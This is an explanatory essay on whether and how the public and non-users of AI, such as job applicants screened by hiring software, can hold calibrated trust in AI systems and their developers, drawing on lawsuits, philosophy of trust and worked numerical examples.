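# Calibrated and Uncalibrated Trust in AI among Non-Users and Society at Large

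## What does it mean to trust AI without using it?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is calibrated when it matches how much trust an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, deserves. Most research on calibrated trust concerns users, who can watch a system work and adjust their trust. A non-user is someone who does not choose or operate the system but whom it may still affect, such as a job applicant or a hospital patient. Non-users can also trust AI too much or too little. It is less clear what their trust consists of, because many of them never made a decision about the system and some do not know it exists.

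Erin Kistler is a non-user in this sense. In January 2026 she and another job applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells candidate-ranking tools to large employers. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, alleges that Eightfold uses "hidden" AI to collect sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and score them from 0 to 5 for potential employers. Bloomberg Law's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the data come from online sources such as social media profiles, and that applicants get no opportunity to correct mistakes. The suit also alleges that the platform labels people "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Kistler's complaint about her own position is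 easy to understand whoever wins. "And they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue," she told the New York Times, as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026).

An applicant in this position depends on the software but doesn't necessarily trust it. Determining whether she does requires distinctions that philosophers draw more sharply than people do in everyday speech.

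### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something while exposed to harm if it fails or has other aims. It always concerns some task. For example, a person may trust her bank to keep her money safe but not to give her investment advice. Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust for a given task, whether or not anyone grants it. The two often differ, since con artists win trust and honest people sometimes fail to. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust that is justified because its object is trustworthy from trust that is justified because the person has good reasons to think so. An applicant who simply assumes that an unseen screening tool is fair may be right, but only by luck, because she had no reasons to think so.

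Reliance requires less than trust. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, borrow a definition on which relying on something to behave in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in this way. Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. On many accounts it is a belief about the other party's goodwill or sense of obligation. The philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates the difference with a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him but do not trust him, and if he treated them badly, he would disappoint them rather than betray them.

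The women in that example have confidence in outside safeguards. Manzini and colleagues describe confidence as "assured reliance". A person expects decent treatment because professional norms, certificates and laws bind the other party, without any belief about that party's character. Patients often rely on a hospital in this way. By the reasoning Manzini and colleagues set out, confidence is also better than trust when people cannot form beliefs about the motives of those they deal with, especially if interests may conflict, and the relationship should then rest on guarantees that reduce the need for trust.

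That fits the job applicant closely. She can hardly judge the character of a software vendor she has never heard of, but she might reasonably expect that some law limits what the vendor may do with her data. Kistler's lawsuit in effect tests whether one does.

### The system and its developer

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust in an AI system from trust in its developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They also distinguish two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that a system or developer can do what it is supposed to do. Alignment trust is the belief that it acts in keeping with the truster's values and interests. This gives four combinations, and a non-user can hold or lack each one separately.

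| | Competence trust | Alignment trust |
|---|---|---|
| **In the system** | A pedestrian expects a driverless car to detect her on a dark road. | An applicant expects a screening tool to rank her on her fitness for the job and not on signs of an old illness. |
| **In the developer** | A patient expects the company behind his hospital's scan-reading software to know how to test it properly. | Someone who has never opened a chatbot expects an AI company to hold back a dangerous model even if a rival is about to release one. |

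The cells depend on one another because, on this account, a capable system requires a developer with the skill to build one, and an aligned system requires a developer with both the skill and the right motives. Good intentions are therefore not enough. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant trained on posts from a forum where non-experts discuss their health. Its advice could sound compelling but be unsafe, even if no one at the company intended that.

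The paper and the chapter on trust in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which sets out the same scheme, both focus on users. A footnote in the chapter acknowledges that a broader discussion would include non-users and society in general, and the paper leaves trust at the level of society to later research.

Putting the applicant in the user's place is not enough to extend the scheme to her. A company has a commercial reason to align an assistant with its users, who may otherwise drop the product (although, as Manzini and colleagues warn, it also has competing incentives). Eightfold has no such reason to align its screening tool with the applicant, because its customers are employers. The tool is likewise "supposed to do" whatever the employer bought it to do. A screening tool could therefore be fully competent by the employer's standard and still work against the applicant, in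 which case making it more competent would leave her worse off.

A lawsuit against Workday, another vendor of hiring software, shows how this might happen. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed a claim in the case to proceed. The plaintiffs say that Workday's tools can screen out people based on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday calls the claims false and says that its technology looks only at job qualifications. The alleged fault need not involve inaccuracy. An employer might find that employment gaps predict something it cares about and be satisfied with the tool.

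In *Humble Machines*, Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues (2022) suspect that something similar explains public distrust more generally. Doubts about performance cannot explain why people prefer human decision-makers even where AI does better. They propose that people perceive AI systems as distrustful of them and fear that a system will unfairly mark them as untrustworthy. This hypothesis concerns people who are subject to a decision, and a user who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little reason for that fear.

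### Who the non-users are

Some people never use AI, or never knowingly use it, but it still affects them through their jobs, the news and images they see, and any accident or misuse large enough to harm people who had no part in it. Ryan notes that people who delegate nothing to AI are also vulnerable to it.

Others meet AI in services they use for different reasons. Someone who visits eBay to bid in an auction, for example, also encounters algorithms that recommend related products. She has some contact with the system and can leave the site, but she chose the service, not the AI.

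Kistler's position is different again, because an employer uses the tool and the result affects her. Patients are in much the same position when a doctor consults a diagnostic system. Theorists can easily overlook them. Zanotti and colleagues cite a definition of trust in medical AI as the physician's willingness to rely on the system without seeking further information about its capabilities. This definition leaves out the patient, who suffers if the system is wrong.

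"Non-user" therefore describes a relation between a person and a system rather than a type of person. A programmer who works with AI all day is a non-user of the tool that her insurer runs on her claim. Everyone is a non-user of most systems, and almost everyone is a non-user of the models that developers run internally and have not released. A single product can also be many systems in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court in November 2026 that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each customer switches on and configures the contested features itself. Someone who sends out fifty job applications may encounter many versions of the software, or none.

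### Why the usual model of trust fails for the public

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that models of user trust do not apply to the public. They focus on a model that AI researchers adapted from studies of the workplace. In the original, a worker judges how trustworthy a colleague is from his ability, benevolence and integrity. She then decides whether to accept the risk of depending on him, acts on that decision, and revises her judgment based on the outcome. Knowles and Richards assume for the sake of argument that an individual comes to trust an AI system in roughly this way, then go through each step for an ordinary member of the public.

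Forming beliefs about an AI system requires the expertise to assess it and the persistence to keep monitoring it. The public has neither for one system, let alone for the growing number in people's lives. People also fail to revise these beliefs, since they have trouble even recognising when they are dealing with AI.

The decision to trust has a similar problem, because nobody can knowingly accept a risk they don't understand. Knowles and Richards also think the question has changed, since whether AI is good for society is a different sort of question from whether a particular task is too risky to leave to a colleague.

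Knowles and Richards go further when they turn to action. To act would be to adopt AI or consent to it, and they argue that the public does neither: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." A defender of the model could answer that people may behave as if they trusted AI, whatever they believe. Knowles and Richards respond that, if the result is the same either way, it is unclear why the beliefs and decisions matter. They also see a practical problem. A worker can sanction a colleague who lets her down, which gives him a reason to behave. Because the public never bought AI, it cannot stop buying it, so its distrust puts no market pressure on companies. They conclude that people can relate to AI only as a kind of institution, through the rules around it and their enforcement, and therefore propose regulation as the remedy.

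Experts cited by Reuters think there has been little litigation over AI in hiring partly because many applicants do not know when employers use it. A lawsuit does not necessarily settle whether AI was used on them. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim against Workday, in a case that began in 2023. In November 2026, the company asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them.

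The point about action seems too strong, since joining a lawsuit with 15,000 others is an action. People will also stop depending on someone they doubt when they get the chance. *Before and beyond trust*, an article on medical AI, cites care.data, an English scheme for sharing patients' health records, as a case where asking doubtful people for their trust backfired.

So distrust can have consequences, provided that people can avoid the AI they distrust. Most non-users either can't avoid it or would have to give up a lot to do so. According to numerous surveys cited by Reuters, more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, so an applicant determined to avoid them would have to give up on most jobs. She also can't pick a better tool, because the employer picks the vendor.

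The lack of feedback is probably worse for calibration than the lack of choice or exit. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites a review which found that trust in virtual and embedded AI tends to start high and fall with use, possibly because people at first expected more than the systems could do, while trust in robots starts low and rises. Most of these studies took place in controlled settings, but in both patterns contact with the system changes people's first impressions, and non-users don't have that contact. Even when non-users can see an outcome, they learn little from it. An applicant might get the same rejection from a fair tool, a biased tool or a tired recruiter with no tool, and only someone with the results of many applicants could begin to tell these apart.

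### Is trust in a machine a category error?

All of this assumes that an AI system is the sort of thing a person can trust, which some philosophers deny. Thomas Metzinger served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, and then called their guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" in a commentary extracted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He wrote that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also worried that robust AI would make an untrustworthy corporation or government more effective at behaving unethically. The applicant faces the same problem on a smaller scale with a competent screening tool.

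Ryan develops this objection by identifying five components of trust between people: confidence that the other will do something, belief in their competence, vulnerability to them, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. In his view, AI can satisfy the first three, but it cannot betray anyone, because only a full moral agent can. The owner of a computer that won't start, or of a dog that tears up the couch, can feel disappointed but not betrayed. AI also lacks the right kind of motive, since it feels no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. AI does meet a "rational" account of trust, which treats trust as just prediction from past performance, but Ryan considers this reliance, not trust.

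Ryan concludes that AI is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, because the word does not apply to it, just as colours do not apply to numbers, in a comparison that Zanotti and colleagues use. He also objects on practical grounds that talk of trustworthy AI helps companies to avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, he thinks the manufacturer should not be able to disclaim responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy.

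One reply appeals to ordinary usage. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. *Trustworthy AI*, a response to critics of one theory of trustworthiness, argues that a philosopher who thinks these people are mistaken should explain the mistake. That is a fair demand, but Ryan can accept that people talk this way and still call such trust misplaced. Zanotti and colleagues would keep the word "trust" for AI and treat trust in AI as a separate notion that shares a core with trust between people.

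A more ambitious reply is that trustworthiness doesn't require goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises Kelp and Simion's account, in which trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its functions, both those its designers intended and those it has a history of performing successfully. On this account a machine can be trustworthy, but this helps a non-user less, because its designers may have intended it to serve somebody else.

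The most relevant reply is that trust in AI is partly trust in the people and institutions behind it. Manzini and colleagues call this trust in a derived sense, which depends on trust in those who design the system and those who check it. Ryan has little reason to object, since he expressly allows trust in the individuals and organisations that develop and use AI. In his terms, competence trust in a system is reliance, and alignment trust in a system is trust in people. That is mostly right, but trust in a system can't be reduced completely to trust in people. AI systems sometimes depart from what their developers intended, so someone who judges a company's motives correctly can still be wrong about its product.

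The people behind a system can also be hard to identify. In its November filings, Workday described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said two different companies had built the three features in dispute, and that employers decide whether and how to use them. An applicant who wanted to trust the people behind her score would have to consider all of these organisations, and she probably knows only the employer's name.

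## What would calibrated trust look like across a society?

An applicant who knows nothing about a screening tool could still trust it too much or too little. Most of the terms for these errors come from research on automation, where the people at risk usually operated the machine. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes cases of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

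### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and undertrust (which they call distrust) falls short of them. Because this definition is only about capabilities, it fits competence trust more easily than alignment trust.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Someone who trusts a well-tested scan reader and an untested symptom checker almost equally has poor resolution, even if she trusts one of them the right amount.

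A trusting person can still have good resolution. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though Lee and See think this explanation needs more research.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. A person whose trust has high functional specificity trusts some functions of a system more than others. Members of the public vary in how specific their trust is. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, one respondent would "never rely on it in a legal dispute", while another warned against blind reliance but thought AI could point out things people had overlooked. The second answer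 is more specific, though the first could be right if the available tools are bad enough.

Trust has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in what a system can do. These changes may happen within minutes for a pilot, but for a non-user the important ones are more likely to be new versions of a system or new uses for it. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who know an older version of an AI assistant may underestimate what it can do after updates, including the harm it can cause.

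### Trust with the right cause

A person can also arrive at the right level of trust by accident. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts an AI model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails. A job applicant's trust in a screening tool is unwarranted for the same reason if she believes the tool is fair because the vendor has a professional website.

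Jacovi and colleagues also insist that trust refers to a "contract", an explicit or implicit expectation about what the system will do. In their credit-scoring example, the loan officer risks lending to someone who defaults, and the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves. The same system could deserve a lot of trust from one of them and little from the other.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, examined 65 papers and found several competing definitions of appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust. They conclude that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Calibration concerns how much people trust a system, while warrant concerns what causes that trust. Warrant matters most when a system changes, because unwarranted trust won't change with it.

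### Three societies with the same average

To apply these ideas to a population, it helps to put numbers on trust. One definition in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues compares two likelihoods: the likelihood that a system will fulfil its contract, and the likelihood that a person assigns to this. On that reading, a system that deserves trust of 0.70 does what it should in 70 cases out of 100, and someone who trusts it at 0.70 believes exactly that. (Whether 0.70 is good enough to depend on is another matter, which varies with the stakes.)

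Suppose that three AI systems deserve trust of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. Everyone in Society A trusts all three at 0.68. Half of Society B trusts all three at 0.98, and the other half trusts all three at 0.38. Everyone in Society C distinguishes between the systems.

| | Deserved trust | Society A | Society B | Society C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best system** | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.98 or 0.38 | 0.90 |
| **Middle system** | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.98 or 0.38 | 0.70 |
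| **Worst system** | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.98 or 0.38 | 0.45 |
| **Average** | 0.683 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.683 |
| **Average absolute error** | | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Average trust is almost exactly right in all three societies. Society A undertrusts the best system by 0.27 and overtrusts the worst by 0.28, so these errors nearly cancel out in the average. They don't cancel in the mean absolute error, which ignores whether trust is too high or too low. By that measure, Society A is off by 0.19 and Society B by 0.30. In Society B, the trusting half overtrusts the worst system by 0.58, and the wary half undertrusts the best by 0.57.

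A national average therefore cannot show whether a society is calibrated. Separate averages for each system would show that Society C is different, but A and B would both average 0.68 for every system. Distinguishing A from B requires knowing how widely people's answers vary.

Average trust can rise while calibration gets worse. If a publicity campaign raised Society A's trust in all three systems to 0.80, its average error would grow from 0.19 to about 0.22. A society can also have good resolution and still be poorly calibrated. If everyone in Society C lowered their trust in each system by 0.30, they would still rank the systems correctly and see the same differences between them, but their average error would be 0.30, as bad as Society B's.

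These figures also give each system equal weight. If the worst system made decisions about millions of people and the best about a few hundred, misjudging the worst would matter much more.

### Accurate trust and justified trust

Society A's errors don't prove that its members are unreasonable. Manzini and colleagues think that what ultimately matters is whether the object of trust is trustworthy, but people have to act on the evidence they have. Suppose the members of Society A know only that systems of this kind work in about 68% of cases, because nobody has published separate results for each one. Then 0.68 is the sensible level of trust in each system, although it is badly wrong for two of the three. The members need better evidence, because thinking more carefully about what they have would not help.

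The split in Society B is harder to defend. If everyone has the same evidence, the two halves can hardly both be justified in holding such different beliefs. But the halves may have seen different evidence. Each could then be reasonable, and the fault would lie with their sources of information.

Evidence can also mislead careful people. If a developer falsified its test results and nobody had reason to suspect it, public trust in its product could be justified and still far too high.

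Manzini and colleagues add that calling trust "justified" could mean either that the evidence permits it or that the evidence requires it, and they choose the first, weaker meaning. On their account, someone who declines to trust a system despite good evidence in its favour hasn't necessarily made a mistake in reasoning, though she may still be undertrusting it.

### Can institutions calibrate a society?

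Few people will ever learn how often even three AI systems work, let alone all the systems that affect them. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) see this as a serious obstacle to calibrated trust, which they consider "fundamentally a learning problem". They argue that people will blindly accept or completely reject even a perfectly safe system if no stakeholder understands it.

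That may be true if nobody understands the system, but it doesn't follow that everyone has to. Lee and See note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because they know how able a particular engineer is. Jacovi and colleagues allow that laypeople can gain warranted trust "by proxy", through experts who have examined a system. The causal link then runs through the experts, who would notice and say so if the system got worse, and the public would trust it less.

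Contessa (2022), in *It Takes a Village to Trust Science*, defends a "thoroughly" social approach to public trust. Open for Debate's *What's The Social Approach to Public Trust in Science?* (2022) explains that, on this view, primarily societies and social groups trust or distrust science, not individuals. Irzik and Kurtulmus, in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, conclude that whether the public's trust in scientists as providers of information is well placed depends on various conditions in society.

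Institutions could help by telling people which AI systems deserve trust, which would move Society A towards Society C, or by changing the systems themselves. If regulators kept every system on the market between 0.65 and 0.75, Society A's uniform trust of 0.68 would never be wrong by more than 0.07, even though its members would have learned nothing. People don't need good resolution when systems differ little. Airline passengers are in roughly this situation, and they rarely compare the safety of different aircraft.

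So a society can be calibrated even though most of its members know little, but that calibration is fragile. If the regulators became careless, Society A would go on trusting everything at 0.68 until something went visibly wrong. Its trust would be warranted only if someone could detect the decline and the public would hear about it. Good decisions by institutions on people's behalf are also not enough. A health service might be right to adopt a diagnostic system, but patients who wrongly fear it may still stay away.

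### Whose values count?

The hardest objection is that alignment trust has no single right level across a society. Whether a scan reader finds tumours is a question of fact, but whether a system or developer deserves alignment trust depends on the truster's values and interests, which differ from person to person. If the objection holds, it makes no sense to call a society's alignment trust too high or too low.

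Even people who agree on a value may disagree about what it requires. Jacovi and colleagues point out that fairness has several formal measures, each covering a different aspect, and that no solution can satisfy them all. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, similarly finds no single correct way to put the characteristics of trustworthiness on a common scale.

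The best reply is to state whose interests are in question and what those interests are. There is a fact about how often a screening tool marks people down for employment gaps caused by illness, and an employer and an applicant could agree on it while disagreeing about whether it is acceptable. Suppose that half the applicants have unbroken work histories and half have gaps, and that the tool treats the first group properly in 98% of cases and the second in 38%. Trust at the average level of 68% would be too low for the first group and too high for the second. If each group instead trusts the tool at the level that fits its own case, the public will be as divided as Society B and yet perfectly calibrated.

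A split in public opinion is therefore not evidence of miscalibration until someone has checked whether the system treats both sides alike. Trust in developers can also reasonably differ. Two people might agree on how likely a company is to delay a risky model, but if one wants new medicines quickly and the other mainly fears accidents, they should not have the same alignment trust in that company.

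This reply makes alignment trust possible to assess, but someone still has to choose the groups and the interests, and a broad group such as "applicants" can hide the people a tool treats worst. Combining the groups into one figure for society also means deciding how much each group counts, which no test of the system can settle. Calibrated trust also doesn't show that a system is acceptable. In the example, the tool keeps treating applicants with gaps badly even though they know exactly how badly it treats them.

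People's interests may not stay fixed either. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. It correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and is injured. Her trust in the tool's measurement was well placed, but she needed to ask a different question. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits problems with known options and outcomes. In other cases there may be no correct answer to check against, and the AI may change the preferences people use to judge it.

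Benk and Sokol write about people who use AI to make decisions, and they object to calibration as a general-purpose framework, not to trust. Their point about preferences applies at least as strongly to the public, since a news feed can influence what its readers want from the news. One could judge the feed by what readers wanted before they saw it, or by what they would want after careful reflection. These standards may conflict, and choosing between them is a question of values.

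The available evidence also limits how precisely trust can be calibrated. People can count a screening tool's failures because it makes thousands of decisions, but they have no such record of how a company behaves in a crisis that has never happened. For alignment trust in developers, the most precise standard available is probably a rough range, since a figure like 0.70 would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

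### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Researchers usually study public trust by asking people about it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), which develops a new questionnaire, defines such trust as ordinary users' "generalized positive expectations" that the technology warrants confidence. A high score on such a questionnaire shows that people expect AI to do well, but not whether their expectations are correct.

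Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, finds the same problem in laboratory research. Most of the studies he criticises explain an AI model to participants and count the explanation as a success if participants trust the model more. But if the model is poor, a good explanation should make them trust it less. Researchers need to know how trustworthy the model is before they can tell whether trust should rise or fall.

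A broad question also hides resolution. If asked for one number for "AI", a careful member of Society C might average her estimates for the three systems and say 0.68, the same answer everyone in Society A would give. Most questionnaires don't ask for a likelihood at all, and a dependability rating of five out of seven has no obvious success rate to compare it with.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications, none of them field studies, and found that researchers most often compare people's trust in more and less reliable systems. If people trust the more reliable system more, they can tell the two apart, but they might still overtrust both. Other studies compare what participants do with what they ideally would do. In one, participants searched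 images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate some of the images to an automated aid. The researchers knew how reliable the aid was, so they could work out that delegating 18 images would show overtrust and delegating only 10 would show undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that people may also delegate to save effort. Non-users usually have nothing to delegate, so this method is of little help with the public.

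Low trust scores are also ambiguous. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most common trust questionnaire on 1,485 people, who watched interactions with both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, rather than a single scale. A person with little trust may therefore distrust a system or have no particular view of it, and many non-users have never heard of the systems that affect them.

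Jacovi and colleagues propose testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it, changing how trustworthy the system is, and measuring trust again. Researchers couldn't ethically make a hospital's diagnostic system worse to see whether patients notice, but they could survey the public before and after systems improve or fail on their own, to see whether trust changes accordingly. They could also ask people questions with checkable answers, such as how many of every 100 cancers an AI system misses when reading scans, and compare the replies with the evidence. Both methods require someone to have measured how well the system works.

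## When should a citizen withhold trust?

Someone who correctly believes that an AI system will do what it should in 70 cases out of 100 still has to decide whether that is good enough. That depends on what she gains if the system works and what she loses if it fails. These gains and losses are often different for the people who use a system than for everyone else it affects.

### The acceptance threshold

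In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman compares placing trust to placing a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner phones the merchant bank Hambros and asks for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard won't release his ship without payment. The manager agrees without a contract. He knows exactly what the bank could lose, has a rougher idea of the future business it could gain, and has to guess whether the shipowner will repay.

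The same three quantities apply to AI. Let p be the probability that a system proves trustworthy, B the benefit to a person if it does, and L her loss if it doesn't, both compared with what would happen without the system. Accepting it pays, on average, when pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Rearranging gives the acceptance threshold:

p > L/(L + B)

Suppose a developer wants to run driverless taxis in a city, and p is the probability that they will be as safe as it promises. A resident who would ride in them stands to gain 4 if they are safe (B) and lose 6 if they are not (L), so she should accept them only if p is above 6/(4 + 6), or 0.60. Her neighbour walks everywhere. He would also lose 6 if the taxis were unsafe, but he would gain only 1 from safe ones, through slightly calmer traffic, so his threshold is 6/(1 + 6), or about 0.86.

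If both of them put p at 0.70, she can expect a net gain of 1.0 (2.8 minus 1.8) and he can expect a net loss of 1.1 (0.7 minus 1.8). She should therefore say yes and he should say no, even though they agree about the taxis. Someone who would gain nothing from the taxis has a threshold of 1, which only certainty could meet.

So if a survey finds that users accept AI more readily than non-users do, the gap doesn't show that either group is miscalibrated. To measure calibration, the pollster would have to ask people how likely they think the system is to work, separately from whether they want it. Correcting a false belief may also leave the decision unchanged. If the neighbour had put p at 0.20, he would have been badly miscalibrated, but persuading him that it is 0.70 still wouldn't give him a reason to accept the taxis.

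Changing the stakes might change whether the neighbour should accept. If the developer had to compensate anyone its taxis injured, and this reduced his L from 6 to 2, his threshold would fall to about 0.67 and he should accept. Coleman describes guarantors who reduce losses in this way. The Amsterdam bank paid the shipyard because Hambros would bear the loss if the shipowner defaulted, so the bank had little need to know whether the shipowner was honest.

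### Where the model falls short

Coleman's examples involve people who voluntarily hand something over, but the neighbour hands over nothing. The taxis will drive past him whatever he thinks of them, so he can accept them only as a citizen, by supporting or tolerating them when he could have voted against them or complained to the council.

The probability is also often unknown, and Coleman thinks it is usually the least well known of the three quantities. This doesn't always matter. If all we know is that p lies between 0.65 and 0.80, the passenger should still accept and the neighbour should still refuse. If p could be between 0.50 and 0.90, both thresholds fall inside the range, and both residents need better evidence to use the formula.

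People may also care how a loss comes about. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered participants a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. Here B is 5 and L is 2, so someone who cares only about the average payoff should gamble if the chance of getting $15 is above about 0.29. Participants required an average chance of 0.32 when a random draw decided both their own payoff and another person's, but 0.54 when the other person decided and could earn more by leaving the participant with $8.

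Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the difference to people's dislike of being betrayed, which adds to the pain of losing the money. The formula gives a threshold of 0.54 if losing $2 through betrayal feels like losing nearly $6. A resident might similarly demand more of the taxis if she fears that the company will knowingly cut corners than if she fears an equally likely technical fault. How much weight a city should give that feeling is debatable, but the feeling isn't a mistake about p. In any case, the formula describes people's behavior poorly. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue from economic games that rational self-interest explains only part of why people trust each other.

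Irreversible losses are a more serious problem. If the taxis merely turn out to be slow and unreliable, the city can withdraw them and will have learned something, so a small trial can be worthwhile even when p is a little below the threshold. But nobody can undo a death, and when a loss is catastrophic, applying the formula also requires a more precise estimate of p than anyone has. If B is 4 and L is 6,000, the threshold is about 0.9993, and for a technology with no track record nobody could tell whether p was slightly above or below that. In such cases, asking whether people could limit or reverse the damage is probably more useful than continuing to refine p.

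Finally, the residents can't each decide for themselves, because the city either allows the taxis or doesn't. Suppose that p is 0.70 and that 60 of every 100 residents are passengers and 40 are walkers. The passengers expect to gain 60 in total and the walkers expect to lose 44, so allowing the taxis produces a net gain of 16. If the proportions were reversed, it would produce a net loss of 26. These sums count a unit of benefit to one resident the same as a unit of loss to another. Even if that is right, they don't settle whether 60 people may impose a risk on 40 who would rather not bear it. In the first case, the passengers could fully compensate the walkers and still gain, which would remove much of the objection, but they may never do so.

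### What misplaced trust and distrust cost

People who trust too much tend to stop checking, which may harm other people. Krishnamurthy's *(White) Tyranny and The Democratic Value of Distrust* recounts how Martin Luther King Jr. negotiated with the merchants of Birmingham, Alabama, before his 1963 campaign there. They promised to take down the humiliating racial signs in their stores, and in return the civil rights movement halted its demonstrations. The merchants took down a few signs, soon put them back, and left the others up.

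The negotiators may have had good reasons to try, but they trusted the merchants more than the merchants deserved. They gave up their main means of pressure in return for a promise, and Black customers who had no part in the talks suffered as a result. A city would put its pedestrians at risk in much the same way if it stopped inspecting driverless taxis because the developer had promised to be careful.

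Undertrust can harm third parties too. *Reasons to Renounce Distrust* (D'Cruz 2017) describes a Delta flight in October 2016 on which a passenger fell unconscious. Dr Cross, a Black physician, offered to help. A flight attendant called her "sweetie" and told her they were looking for "actual physicians", which delayed care for the passenger, who had distrusted nobody. A patient is in a similar position if his doctor wrongly dismisses a good diagnostic system.

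People can also lose out by distrusting AI. Manzini and colleagues point out that AI assistants may come to control access to healthcare or government benefits, so that those who refuse to use them fall further behind. They expect this distrust to be concentrated in groups such as older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off.

### The case for distrust as a default

If both errors do harm, someone with little evidence needs a reason to lean one way. The political scientist Pippa Norris thinks people commonly underestimate the risks of trusting authorities too much, and she recommends scepticism. According to WAPOR's *In Praise of Skepticism*, a summary of a lecture she gave in 2022, cynics underestimate how well authorities perform and credulous people overestimate it. Sceptics judge authorities by their past performance and by the guardrails that deter dishonesty.

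A sceptic can therefore end up trusting. In an article in The Political Quarterly, "skeptical trust" means correctly judging a political system to be trustworthy, "skeptical mistrust" means correctly judging it not to be, and "cynical mistrust" means not trusting it when one should. The acceptance threshold complicates this scheme, because the neighbour who refused the taxis at a p of 0.70 might look like a cynic if they turned out to be safe, even though he made no error.

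Norris's evidence comes from surveys in more than 100 societies. *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), a review of her book of the same name, explains that trust in government follows the government's measured quality in countries where information flows freely, but not in authoritarian ones. Norris calls trust in authoritarian governments "credulous". The reviewer objects that people are hardly credulous for accepting the only information their state allows them. Non-users of AI have a milder version of this problem when a developer holds most of the evidence about its own system, so Norris's motto, "trust but verify", is of little help to them.

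Krishnamurthy makes a stronger case for distrust. Drawing on King's writings, she defines it as a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act as justice requires. King distrusted white moderates in this sense even though he thought many of them meant well. He expected them to do nothing, out of fear or a lack of understanding, unless they were pressured. A citizen could distrust a well-meaning AI company on similar grounds if they expected competition to push it into releasing a system too early.

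In Krishnamurthy's account, this distrust moved King and his supporters to act. They held sit-ins, boycotted shops and marched. At one point the police had 2,500 of them in jail. The national attention led to negotiations, and in June 1963 President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill. Krishnamurthy compares distrust to James Madison's constitutional checks and balances, which assume that neither citizens nor officials will reliably restrain themselves. She argues that change would have come much later or not at all if King had kept trusting white moderates.

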